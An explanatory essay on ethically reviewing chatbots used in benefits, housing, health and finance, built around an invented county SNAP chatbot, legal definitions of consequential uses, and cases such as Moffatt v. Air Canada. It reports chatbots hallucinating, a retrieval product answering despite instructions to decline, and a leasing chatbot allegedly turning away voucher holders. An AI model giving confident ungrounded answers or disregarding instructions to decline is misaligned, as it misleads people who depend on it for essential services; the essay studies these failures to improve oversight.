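# Ethical review of chatbots in high-stakes services

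## What these chatbots are and what a review before launch does

A chatbot, or conversational agent, is software that people use by writing or speaking in ordinary language. Many chatbots handle small matters such as pizza orders, but people use others to reach services they cannot easily do without. *Ethical issues of conversational agents* (2022), by the French national digital ethics committee (CNPEN), lists healthcare, social support, education, banking and insurance among the fields that already use chatbots. *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (Axios, 2026) reported that some US states were rolling out chatbots to answer eligibility questions about Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes, and that advocates saw little evidence of safeguards. A review examines, before launch and again after major changes, whether an organisation should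 use a chatbot at all and under what conditions.

What a reviewer needs to look for depends heavily on how the chatbot produces its replies.

### One question, four kinds of chatbot

A retired man of 62 who lives on Social Security might ask a chatbot whether he has to work to keep his benefits from SNAP, the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which many Americans still call food stamps.

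The right answer is complicated because SNAP has two sets of work rules. The general work requirements exempt him because he is over 60. But he is subject to a separate time limit, which ends benefits after three months unless the person works, or combines work with certain study, for at least 80 hours a month (Axios, *New SNAP work requirements go into effect*, 2026). Until July 2025 the time limit applied to people aged 18 to 54. Congress then raised the upper age to 64, as the Food and Nutrition Service informed state agencies in *SNAP Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025* (2025). Retirement benefits alone do not exempt him, according to the US Department of Agriculture's guidance for states, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) Provisions of the One Big Beautiful Bill* (2026). He would be exempt if he received disability benefits, cared for an incapacitated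 person or lived in an area with a waiver.

A scripted chatbot sends replies that people wrote in advance. *Neural Approaches to Conversational Information Retrieval* (Gao, Bennett and colleagues, 2022) traces the type back to ELIZA, a 1966 program that used simple rules to rewrite users' statements as questions. Later versions classify what the user wants, pick out details such as an age, keep track of the conversation and then choose the next step. Such a chatbot would classify the retired man's message as something like "SNAP work rules" and send the paragraph stored for that topic. Code for America, a non-profit that works with governments on digital services, suggests in *Designing Chatbots That Improve the Experience of Accessing Benefits* that agencies can start this way, with templated replies and clickable options. Scripted chatbots are easier to review because staff can read every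 stored answer before launch. But stored answers can go out of date. A paragraph written in spring 2025 would tell the man that the time limit applies only up to age 54, which was true then. The software can also match his message to the wrong paragraph.

A chatbot built on a language model writes each new reply using patterns from its training text. It can handle phrasings that no script-writer foresaw, but it also hallucinates, meaning that it presents false statements as fact. Years of web pages give 54 as the upper age, and an answer based on them would look just as fluent as a correct one. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), Do Rosario, Younes and Pires asked an OpenAI model 1,000 short factual questions, with no documents to consult and its reasoning switched off, and about 56% of the responses were wrong. The questions came from a benchmark designed to be difficult, so that rate shouldn't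 be expected on SNAP questions.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, which *Semantic Entanglement in Vector-Based Retrieval* (2026) traces to a 2020 paper by Lewis and colleagues. The organisation loads a set of approved documents, and software cuts them into passages. When a question arrives, the system searches for the passages that fit it best and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. In the test by Do Rosario and colleagues, three commercial products of this kind reduced wrong answers to 2–3%.

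That is a large improvement, but the errors that remain are harder to spot. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes three ways the method can fail. The search can miss the right passage, the system can drop it before the model receives it, or the model can receive it and still answer wrongly. The retired man is at risk from the first. USDA's guidance states in one answer that people aged 60 to 64 are not subject to the general work requirements, and two answers later that they are subject to the time limit. If the search returns only the earlier answer, the model tells him that he does not need to work and cites a passage that is true, current and official, so checking the citation would not reveal the error.

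*SoK* (2026) describes the same problem in general terms, as retrieving passages that are on topic but insufficient. It cites legal research tools that hallucinated at rates of up to 33% despite using retrieval. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports that retrieving more passages found the right one more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell.

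If the county's files do not record whether the man's area has a waiver, the chatbot ought to decline to answer. Do Rosario and colleagues tested this with 18 questions whose answers were missing from the document store, asking each three times. A product from CustomGPT.ai answered anyway in 17% of trials, OpenAI's in 22% and Google's in 98%, although the Google product had been instructed to decline in such cases. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, and 18 questions is a small set. The gap between the two lowest rates could be chance, but Google's rate is too high for chance to explain. The behaviour is easy to miss because 33 of Google's 53 answers were correct. The model supplied them from its training, and an ordinary accuracy score would have counted them as successes. The researchers distinguish hallucinations, which are false, from ungrounded answers, which lack support in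 the documents whether or not they are true. A benefits office has reason to worry about both, since an ungrounded answer that happens to be right gives no assurance that the next one will be.

Some designs use fixed formulas, rather than the language model, to make the decision. In *PeerCoPilot* (2025), an assistant for behavioural health organisations, the model extracts facts such as age, monthly income and savings, and formulas use them to determine eligibility. The model can still extract a fact incorrectly, and someone has to update the formulas when Congress changes an age limit.

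An agent can carry out actions as well as answer questions, such as looking up a case or submitting a form. *SoK* explains that later steps can build on a false claim from an earlier one. An agent that wrongly concluded that the man was exempt might record this in his file and close his request for help with finding work. He might see the wrong answer on his screen but not the wrong entry in his file.

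### The people around the chatbot

The following example is invented, and all its figures are assumptions. A county benefits office adds a chatbot to its website to answer questions about food, health and cash benefits. The chatbot handles 60,000 conversations a month, using retrieval-augmented generation over documents the office has approved. At launch it can explain rules, but it cannot open case files, decide who is eligible or submit anything. The county would like it to submit forms later.

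The company that sells the county this chatbot is the supplier. The county, which offers the service and puts the chatbot in front of its users, is the service owner, often called the deployer in laws. The distinction matters because the service owner answers to the public for a system it may not understand. Axios describes a case in Arkansas that involved an algorithm for allocating home care, not a chatbot. Kevin De Liban, who successfully sued the state over the algorithm, found that for more than a year and a half nobody on the state's staff could explain how it worked. Many developers treat how their algorithms work as proprietary.

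Front-line staff are the county's caseworkers and call-centre employees. They take over conversations that the chatbot cannot finish, and they need the means to do so. New York tried adding live chat to Wanda, the virtual assistant of its nutrition programme for women, infants and children. Code for America found that the state's chat staff had no access to the case systems and often had to refer people to local agencies. Nearly half of the people who used Wanda believed they were starting an application. A parent who leaves such a chat wrongly thinking the paperwork is under way has lost time, even if every answer was accurate.

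People can also depend on a chatbot they have never used. SNAP treats a household as a unit, so a wrong answer to the retired man can also harm his wife. Caseworkers use chatbots too, and a client would have no way of knowing that a caseworker's answer came from one. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, gave 125 caseworkers from non-profit organisations in Los Angeles a test of 45 difficult SNAP questions. Some worked alone, and others saw a suggestion beside each question that the researchers had deliberately made right or wrong. Caseworkers without suggestions averaged 49%, and those who saw suggestions that were 96–100% accurate scored 27 percentage points higher. But on the questions that caseworkers found easiest unaided, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two-thirds.

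### Microsoft's guidelines of 2018

The idea that some chatbots need special care because of the services they handle owes much to ten guidelines that Microsoft published on 14 November 2018. Lili Cheng, then the company's vice president for conversational AI, singled out bots that help people with information about employment, finances, physical health and mental well-being. Cheng wrote that in those situations Microsoft's teams had learned to stop and ask whether people should be involved to provide "judgement, expertise and empathy".

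The company's training material for developers, *Take special care if your bot will support consequential use cases*, supplies the definition. A use case is consequential if being denied the service would have "meaningful and significant impacts" on a person's everyday life. For such uses Microsoft wants a human hand-off to be available always and immediately, and it accepts that the right decision may be to use no bot at all. In brief, the ten guidelines, which Gao and colleagues list in full, are these:

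1. State the bot's purpose, and take special care with consequential uses.
2. Be open about using a bot.
3. Pass the user to a person when the exchange exceeds the bot's competence.
4. Respect cultural norms and guard against misuse.
5. Make the bot reliable.
6. Treat people fairly.
7. Respect privacy.
8. Handle data securely.
9. Make the bot accessible.
10. Accept responsibility.

Microsoft's definition is based on denial, which is a little narrow for the county's case. The county's chatbot doesn't deny anyone anything, but it can mislead the retired man, who then fails to report his hours and loses his benefits three months later. A use is better called consequential when a wrong answer, a refusal or a failure can cause someone to lose an important service, right or opportunity, or harm their health or safety. Laws and suppliers' policies now set their own criteria. Microsoft has also used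 the term more loosely on another training page, *Design your bot so that it respects relevant cultural norms*, which applies it to controversial topics and any publicly accessible programming interface.

Cheng called the guidelines "a work in progress", and the people who apply them must make the hardest decisions themselves. Microsoft's *Ensure your bot is reliable* asks developers what error rate is acceptable for their bot and adds that the answer depends on the field. The ten guidelines don't prescribe any test or name a person or body with the authority to refuse a launch.

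They also come from a time when most business chatbots followed scripts. *Building responsible and trustworthy conversational AI* (2019) describes how the company applied them to an assistant that emailed potential customers. The assistant flagged a conversation for staff when it could not determine what the customer wanted, or when the customer asked for something outside its programming. The marketing team tracked how accurately it recognised customers' intent. Both practices made sense for a scripted chatbot, which eventually runs out of replies. A language model seldom does, as the Google product's 98% suggests, so a service owner now has to deliberately build in a trigger for handing over to staff. A chatbot can also recognise that the retired man is asking about work rules and still get the rule wrong, so testers have to grade its answers, not just its recognition of intent.

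Responsibility has also become harder to assign. Microsoft told developers that they would almost always be legally responsible for a bot that broke the law. That was simple enough when one organisation wrote the script and ran the service. In the county's case, the supplier built the chatbot, while the county chose the documents and made the chatbot available to the public.

### How the review differs from other checks

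Several other checks take place around the same time, and an organisation that has passed them can easily think it has done its ethical review.

Legal compliance is about whether the chatbot breaks a rule. Microsoft's *Responsible bots* tells readers that its guidelines are not legal advice and that they must check the law separately. *To chat or bot to chat* argues that deciding whether to build a mental health chatbot at all requires an overall ethical evaluation as well as legal compliance. Security testing uses its own methods to look for ways an attacker could extract data or make the chatbot misbehave. Microsoft's *Summary and resources* refers developers to a separate threat-modelling tool for this.

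Research ethics approval, which protects the participants in a study, causes more confusion because of its name. For example, Google DeepMind's research ethics committee gave a favourable opinion on *STELA*, a project in which focus groups discussed rules for AI systems. Such an approval covers how researchers treat the people in the groups. If the county ran a trial with volunteers and obtained one, it would not cover opening the chatbot to everyone.

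Ethical review deals with what remains, much of which is conflict between reasonable aims. CNPEN holds that such conflicts must be decided case by case, considering the goal, the technical limits and users' short- and long-term interests. The invented county shows why no other check can replace ethical review. Suppose that its chatbot gave wrong answers at the 2–3% rate of the commercial products, with one answer per conversation. That would mean 1,200 to 1,800 wrong answers a month, without any attacker and quite possibly without any breach of law, though the rate might not carry over to benefits questions. But residents who cannot get an answer from the chatbot may have to wait on hold for a caseworker, and the caseworkers in Los Angeles, working alone on deliberately hard questions, got about half of them wrong. The reviewers have to find out which residents would receive the wrong answers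 and how each mistake would harm them, and then judge whether the county should launch.

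## Deciding whether a use is consequential

The invented county cannot give all the software on its website a full ethical review, so someone has to decide which software needs one. Four legal definitions are especially relevant: "high-risk" in the European Union's AI Act, "high-impact" in a US federal memorandum, "consequential decision" in Colorado and "significant decision" in California. They list many of the same fields and differ more in how closely software must be involved in a decision before any duties arise. The county's chatbot is probably not involved closely enough to fall under any of the four.

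### Four legal definitions

The EU's AI Act classifies systems largely by their intended purpose. Its Annex III lists sensitive uses in fields such as education, employment, credit and law enforcement. For public benefits, the entry covers systems that authorities intend to use to evaluate people's eligibility, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits. Article 6(3), as adopted in 2024, then exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do one of four things:

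- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it
- prepare material for an assessment

A system that profiles people, meaning it automatically evaluates their personal characteristics, remains high-risk whatever its task. The duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Slovenian regulator AKOS gives the new start date as 2 December 2027.

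Memorandum M-25-21, which the US Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies only to federal agencies. Under it, AI is high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's health, housing, credit or access to critical government services. This applies even when a person oversees the decision. The memorandum also lists uses that agencies must presume to be high-impact when the output is a principal basis for what the agency does. One entry covers people's ability to apply for critical federal benefits. An official who thinks a listed use does not qualify must put the reasons in writing and notify the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency must publish a summary.

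The memorandum has two exemptions that matter for chatbots. Small, short pilots can go ahead without all the safeguards if the chief AI officer certifies them. Software that follows only rules written by people does not count as AI, so the memorandum would not cover a scripted chatbot that still gave 54 as the upper age for the SNAP time limit, even though that chatbot would mislead the retired man of 62 just as badly. The Federation of American Scientists noted in 2026 that the memorandum had replaced the Biden administration's guidance, and Brookings describes how it merged the earlier "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one. Agencies had 365 days, until April 2026, to document their safeguards. The memorandum is the only one of the four sets of rules whose main duties were in effect in December 2026.

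The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, replaced a 2024 law that the state never implemented. It defines a consequential decision as a decision, determination or action about a person that relates to their access to, or eligibility for, something in one of seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and public benefits. A change in price or terms also counts if it is likely to limit or effectively deny access. The Act covers software that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

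The Act has an exemption for chatbots, which covers software that answers consumers' questions or gives them information, referrals or recommendations. The exemption applies only if the software is not contracted, marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions, and an acceptable use policy prohibits using its output in such decisions.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it. The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date, and these were still a draft at the public hearing on 26 October. A separate Chatbot Safety Act also takes effect that day. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, this second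 act requires operators to disclose that users are dealing with AI and prohibits them from presenting a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. Operators may therefore have duties under it even if their chatbot is exempt from the law on decisions.

California has the narrowest definition, which Zweifel-Keegan (2026) describes in *A view from DC*. The rules apply only when a business uses the software's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. The decision has to provide or deny something in finance, housing, education, employment or health care. Insurance and public benefits are not on the list. The rules cover only companies that have annual revenue of at least about $28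 million, handle the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing such information. The regulations took effect at the start of 2026, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *Navigating the CPPA's New Regulations on Automated Decision-Making* reported, but the duties for automated decisions begin on 1 January 2027.

### Suppliers' usage policies

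A contract can bind a service owner where no law does. Companies that provide language models publish usage policies. A supplier that builds a chatbot on one of these models has to pass their conditions on to its customers or risk losing access to the model.

The 29 October 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies prohibited customers from automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. These areas included housing, employment, credit, insurance, medicine and essential government services. The policies also prohibited tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional.

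Anthropic's usage policy of 15 September 2025 set two conditions for consumer-facing uses in fields such as law, health care, insurance, finance, employment and housing. A qualified professional had to review the advice or decision before it became final or reached the consumer, and the business had to tell users that AI had helped produce it.

OpenAI's rule on government services concerned decisions, and the county's chatbot makes none. Anthropic's conditions also applied to advice and recommendations. If the chatbot's answers about health coverage, for example, counted as advice in one of the listed fields, a qualified person would have to read each answer before the resident did. At two minutes for each of the 60,000 conversations, this would take 2,000 hours a month, or more than 12 full-time staff, and residents would no longer get immediate answers. A county in this position should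 find out which model its supplier uses and ask for written confirmation of how the model's provider classifies the use. It should also get the policy in force on the day it signs, because both companies revise their policies, sometimes substantially.

### Informing, advising, deciding and acting

Most of these definitions depend on the distinction between informing, advising, deciding and acting, which is clear in principle but hard to maintain in a conversation. For example, the retired man asks whether he has to work to kehis SNAP benefits. A chatbot informs him if it states the rule that the time limit applies up to age 64, with certain exemptions. It advises him if it applies the rule to his circumstances and tells him that he has no hours to report. It makes a decision if its output determines whether the office treats him as exempt. It acts if it changes something outside the conversation,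 such as by entering the exemption in his file.

Information easily becomes advice. The man has given his age and asked what he has to do. If the chatbot replies that people over 60 are exempt from the general work requirements, it has only stated a true general rule, but any sensible 62-year-old will conclude that he doesn't have to work. Labeling the reply "for information only" does not change what he will do next. Colorado's exemption avoids the need to separate information from advice by treating information and recommendations to consumers alike. This makes the law easier to apply, but it also allows a chatbot to give quite specific advice and remain exempt.

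Whether a chatbot advises or helps to decide can depend on who reads the answer. Suppose that it produces a sentence saying that the man has not met the work requirement. Shown to him, the sentence is probably exempt in Colorado. Shown to a caseworker who then ends his benefits, it may have materially influenced a consequential decision, even though the wording is identical. A county that lets caseworkers consult the public chatbot about particular clients could turn an exempt tool into a covered one without changing any of its software. (If the county were in Colorado, its lawyers would also have to establish whether it is "a person doing business" there, since the Act places its duties on such persons.)

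A chatbot can also act without anyone having made what an office would recognise as a decision. If it closes the man's request for help, or never offers to pass him to a caseworker, he may lose access to the service even though his file contains no refusal. The Colorado and federal definitions both include actions as well as decisions, and the Office of Management and Budget mentions an application that "silently declines to take an action" as a possible source of risk. However, Colorado excludes routine work such as customer service triage and administrative routing if it does not materially influence access. This exclusion would probably cover a chatbot that sends housing questions to the housing desk, but it would be harder to defend for one that decides who may speak to a caseworker.

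The most important gap appears when the user is the one who acts on the answer. If a man loses his benefits because he believed a chatbot's wrong answer, the benefits office has applied the rule correctly, and nobody there consulted the chatbot. Colorado's Act requires an explanation and an opportunity for human review when software has materially influenced an adverse decision, but the chatbot had no part in the office's decision. A human reviewer would probably uphold that decision anyway, because the mistake occurred in a conversation months earlier.

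### The case for a narrow definition and for a broad one

A narrow definition makes obligations clear and exempts trivial tools. Several commenters on California's draft rules warned that the definition could cover spreadsheets, calculators and databases, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, and the state's privacy agency narrowed it. Colorado's legislators exempted calculators and spell-checkers by name. A broad definition would also be hard to enforce. Colorado's Department of Law, for example, could not supervise every chatbot that answers a question about rent. Only the attorney general can enforce the state's Act, and the legislature gave the department $46,190 for the 2026–27 financial year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra full-time post.

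The argument over Colorado's draft rules shows how hard it is to decide which uses are consequential. Under the draft of 6 October, regulators would presume that software had materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker had reviewed that output and the outcome was consistent with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objects on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this confuses correlation with causation. A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, and this would happen more often with more accurate software. Consumer groups including the EPIC privacy centre pressed for stronger rules at the same hearing.

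Crenshaw is right that agreement alone does not prove influence, but there is good reason to start by suspecting it. The Los Angeles caseworkers whom Gosciak and colleagues tested often accepted wrong suggestions, even on the questions they found easiest when working alone. The draft also lets a business rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that its reviewer independently examined substantial information. That seems fair to ask of a business that relies on its reviewer as a safeguard.

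Crenshaw also wants to exclude software that applies fixed criteria, such as eligibility thresholds, because it exercises no discretion. This is less convincing, because if someone forgets to change an age threshold from 54 to 64, the software gives the wrong result to everyone between those ages. The lack of discretion makes the error easier to find but doesn't reduce the harm.

The table below also tests the narrow definitions by applying them to the county's chatbot and three other invented ones. One takes pizza orders. One interviews people who want to rent a flat and gives each a score, which an employee of the landlord reviews. One renews prescriptions for a clinic without a clinician checking each renewal. The table assumes that all the duties are already in force and, for the federal memorandum, that a federal agency runs the service.

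| Chatbot | EU AI Act | Federal memorandum | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza orders | No | No | No | No |
| County benefits information | Probably not, as it does not evaluate eligibility | Probably not, as its answers are not the basis of an agency decision | No, with a suitable acceptable use policy | No, as public benefits are not listed |
| Rental screening | Perhaps, if it assesses creditworthiness | Yes, if the score is a principal basis for the decision | Yes, if the score affects the outcome | No, if the employee's review meets the test |
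| Prescription renewal | Perhaps, through the rules on medical devices | Yes | Largely exempt for a clinic in Colorado | Perhaps, if the rules cover the clinic |

The narrow definitions correctly exclude the pizza chatbot but do worse on the others. Colorado's Act largely exempts the clinic, as it does other health-care providers covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. This may be sensible, since other authorities supervise medicine. But a reviewer who took "exempt" to mean "low stakes" would approve the chatbot most capable of physically injuring someone without examining it closely.

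Colorado and California treat the rental chatbot differently because an employee is involved in the decision. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives the example of an apartment building that uses a score to set security deposits. An employee reviews the score and the information behind it, but the building still owes an explanation to an applicant who has to pay a higher deposit. California's rules would not cover a similar system if the reviewer had the right knowledge and authority.

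A broad definition, based on what people stand to lose, includes the county's chatbot. The objection is that it also includes almost everything else. A leaflet, a search engine or a neighbour can also misstate an age limit. Taken literally, a definition that covers anything people might act on would require the county to review every page on its website.

The objection is a strong argument against imposing legal duties, with notices and penalties, on every such tool, but a much weaker one against an internal decision about which tools to examine carefully. Staff read a leaflet before the county prints it, and every resident gets the same text, but nobody can read the chatbot's replies in advance, and a wrong one may reach only the person least able to recognise it. Including a harmless tool also takes little time at this stage, perhaps an hour to work through a few questions.

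The county should therefore use the legal definitions to find out which duties it has, and the broad definition to decide whether the chatbot needs an ethical review. The Office of Management and Budget does something similar in a single document. Its mandatory safeguards depend on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision, but its description of how risks arises includes AI that "merely informs" a decision. Even that wording concerns decisions and actions, so a service owner has to extend it to the choices users make for themselves.

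### Five questions to ask

The reviewer should begin by listing what people will use the chatbot for, task by task, including things they are likely to ask that nobody planned for. For each task there are five questions:

1. What does someone lose if the answer is wrong, or if the chatbot refuses or fails?
2. Can the loss be undone, and how soon?
3. Is there another route to the same service?
4. Who are the users?
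5. How much will they rely on the answer?

The first question determines the classification. A use is consequential if a plausible error could deprive someone of an important service, right or opportunity, or harm their health or safety, even if most errors would be harmless. The other four questions indicate how thorough the review has to be. Reviewers should not use them to exclude a serious use, because it is too easy to claim that people have another route when, for example, that route is a telephone line nobody answers.

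For the pizza chatbot, a wrong answer usually means the wrong pizza. The customer notices on opening the box and gets a refund, and could have ordered by phone instead. Even if the chatbot took 60,000 orders a month and got 2–3% of them wrong, it would annoy only 1,200 to 1,800 customers. But a customer may also ask whether the pesto contains nuts. A wrong answer to that could put someone in hospital, so this use is consequential, although the rest are not. The restaurant can have the chatbot show the kitchen's allergen list or pass the question to staff, and then check that this works, without a long review of the whole chatbot. Classifying the chatbot as a whole would have either missed the allergy risk or treated every use as consequential.

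The county's chatbot also answers many harmless questions, such as when the office opens, but its answers about eligibility and deadlines are consequential because people can lose their health coverage or money for food. The harm may be slow to appear, as it was for the retired man. Even if the county later restores his benefits, he and his wife will have had to buy food without them in the meantime. Residents can telephone a caseworker, but they may have to wait. Many users have little money to fall back on, and some will be ill or have limited English.

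They also have good reason to rely on an answer from a government website. If we assume that 5% of the 60,000 conversations concern the time limit and that 2–3% of those answers are wrong, the chatbot gives 60 to 90 wrong answers about it each month. If a third of the people who receive them don't check, 20 to 30 people a month act on a wrong answer. That number is small compared with the pizza chatbot's errors, but each of these people could lose benefits.

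The rental chatbot can cause an applicant to lose a home. A mistake is hard to undo because the landlord may have let the flat to someone else by the time anyone notices. Other landlords are an alternative only if they don't use the same score. The reviewer needs to assess how much the landlord's employees rely on the score, since an applicant can distrust the chatbot completely and still lose the flat. That means finding out how often employees decide against the score and what happens when they do.

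The prescription chatbot might renew a medicine that has become dangerous because the patient has started taking another one, or it might refuse a medicine that the patient cannot safely stop. Either error could cause permanent harm. Patients could see a doctor instead, but perhaps not before their tablets run out. They all need medication, and because the chatbot issues the renewal itself, they have little opportunity to check its judgement. This use needs the most demanding review of the four, whatever its legal category.

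Some cases will remain doubtful, such as a chatbot that only tells people which documents to bring to an appointment. A missing document might mean a second bus journey or a missed deadline. It is reasonable to treat such a use as consequential unless someone signs a written explanation of why it isn't, much as federal officials must when they remove a listed use from the high-impact category.

The classification applies only to the tasks on the list. The county eventually wants its chatbot to submit forms. A mistake in that task could affect an application directly, even if the resident never acts on a wrong answer, and the exemption for chatbots that only talk to consumers might no longer apply. The county would need to answer the five questions again for form submission before enabling it.

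## How a chatbot raises the stakes of access to a service

The invented county's chatbot can affect whether people ever ask for benefits, and they may not realise that it has. People use it on the benefits office's website while they are still working out whether to apply, what to send and whom to ask. A resident who sits down with a caseworker has already reached the office, and the caseworker can open the file, ask a follow-up question and notice a misunderstanding.

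### Acting on a wrong answer

A dispute over air fares shows how a chatbot can mislead someone who relies on it. Air Canada offers reduced fares to passengers who travel because of a death in the immediate family. On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's date, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduction on 17 November and spent months emailing the airline. An employee eventually conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

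In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Moffatt had to prove negligent misrepresentation. That meant showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was inaccurate or misleading and was made negligently, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the airline was responsible for everything on it.

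The link to the correct page did not help Air Canada either. Rivers found that Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not, and awarded him 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. A correct citation underneath a wrong answer may therefore not protect a service owner.

The decision has limited legal weight because, as Business Law Today points out, the tribunal is not a court. Air Canada also defended itself poorly. It gave no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms without producing them. A company that could show careful testing might do better. Moffatt had kept a screenshot and could calculate the loss from two prices. The retired man who asked about SNAP's work rules probably wouldn't have a screenshot, and he would discover the mistake only when his benefits stopped.

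### Whether a citizen has the same remedy

Rivers based the airline's duty of care on "their commercial relationship as a service provider and consumer". The retired man has not bought anything from the county, so he could not use Moffatt's argument unchanged.

In the United States he would also face the Supreme Court's 1990 decision in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond*. Charles Richmond, a former Navy welder with a disability pension, asked Navy staff how much he could earn without losing it. They gave him a rule that Congress had since changed. He worked extra hours as a school bus driver and lost six months of payments. The Court held that an official's wrong advice cannot oblige the government to pay money that no statute authorises. A chatbot that gave the retired man the old age limit for SNAP would make much the same mistake as the Navy staff.

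*Richmond* concerned the federal treasury, and state courts may treat a county differently. Federal SNAP regulations require agencies to restore benefits that a household lost through the agency's error. A lawyer could argue that a wrong answer from the county's chatbot is such an error, but the man would first have to find a lawyer and show what the chatbot had told him. His remedy is therefore less certain than a customer's, and he can't switch providers as a customer can.

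The county could reduce this disadvantage by deciding before launch to treat the chatbot's mistakes as its own. It cannot waive a federal age limit, but it could use the discretion it does have, for example by accepting a late document from anyone whose transcript shows that the chatbot misled them.

### People who never apply

Elizabeth Richardson wanted to rent a flat at Northgate Court, a complex in Wheeling, Illinois, that Harbor Group managed. She had a housing choice voucher, a government rent subsidy for people with low incomes, often called Section 8. The chatbot that served as the leasing agent on the company's website told her that the company would not accept her voucher. She complained to Open Communities, a fair-housing organisation near Chicago, which investigated for more than six months and then joined her in suing the Harbor Group companies and their supplier, PERQ.

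Open Communities' *Fair Housing Lawsuit Challenges Discriminatory AI Tools Used by Local Housing Provider* (2023) alleged that the companies used a preprogrammed chatbot to detect voucher holders, tell them of a blanket ban on vouchers, and turn them away before they could apply. WBEZ's *Lawsuit alleges AI was used to discriminate against renters using housing vouchers* reported that Illinois prohibits landlords from discriminating over a tenant's source of income. The federal claim was about race, since a voucher ban mostly excludes African Americans, who make up 78% of voucher holders in Illinois.

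The parties settled in January 2024, before any court had ruled on the allegations. Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement* quotes the consent decree, in which the defendants admitted no wrongdoing. Harbor Group agreed not to deny voucher holders housing solely because of their source of income, and to report voucher applications and denials in eight states for two years. PERQ agreed not to supply any client with a chatbot that unlawfully rejects voucher holders. The financial terms remain confidential, according to Open Communities (2024).

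If the allegations were true, the chatbot accurately stated an unlawful policy, and it would have passed a test that compared its replies with the landlord's policy. Reviewers therefore need to check whether the approved answers are lawful, as well as whether the chatbot gives them.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan's *Administrative Burden* (2018) divides the burdens of dealing with the state into learning costs, such as finding out whether you qualify; compliance costs, such as filling in forms and collecting documents; and psychological costs, such as stress and stigma. A good chatbot can greatly reduce the learning costs. But a wrong "no" can be final, because people who believe it stop checking whether they qualify, and few will collect payslips for a benefit they think they can't have. It can also have a psychological cost. Richardson felt "discouraged" and "devalued", according to the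 complaint quoted in The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024).

Even a little information can affect whether people claim a benefit. *Take-Up and Targeting* (Finkelstein and Notowidigdo, 2019) describes an experiment with about 30,000 elderly people who probably qualified for SNAP but did not receive it. Over nine months, 6% of those the researchers did not contact enrolled, compared with 11% of those sent a message saying they probably qualified and 18% of those who were also offered help applying. The experiment did not test wrong information, but if a message can nearly double enrolment, a confident "no" from the benefits office could plausibly reduce it.

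The error would also leave little trace. When an office rejects an application, it sends a notice that gives a reason and explains how to appeal. Suppose instead that a woman in the invented county asks whether she can get SNAP while working part-time, and the chatbot wrongly replies that she earns too much. She has no reason to suspect a mistake, so she thanks it and doesn't apply or complain. The office's figures for applications, refusals and appeals do not include her. Even the transcript, if the county keeps it, looks like a success, with a clear question, a quick answer and a polite ending. The county would find the error only if someone read the conversations that ended in a "no" and checked them against the rules.

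The Harbor Group decree has a similar weakness. A renter who gives up after reading the chatbot's reply never applies, so the company has no denial to report.

### Getting stuck

Some people know that a chatbot has failed them but still cannot reach anyone else. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main US regulator of consumer finance, collected examples from bank customers in 2023. The ten largest US commercial banks all used chatbots then, and about 37% of the population had used one in the previous year. The CFPB's *Chatbots in consumer finance* found them useful for basic enquiries but less effective as problems became more complex. Customers with problems beyond a chatbot's abilities could get stuck in what the agency called "doom loops", receiving the same unhelpful replies repeatedly with no way to reach a person.

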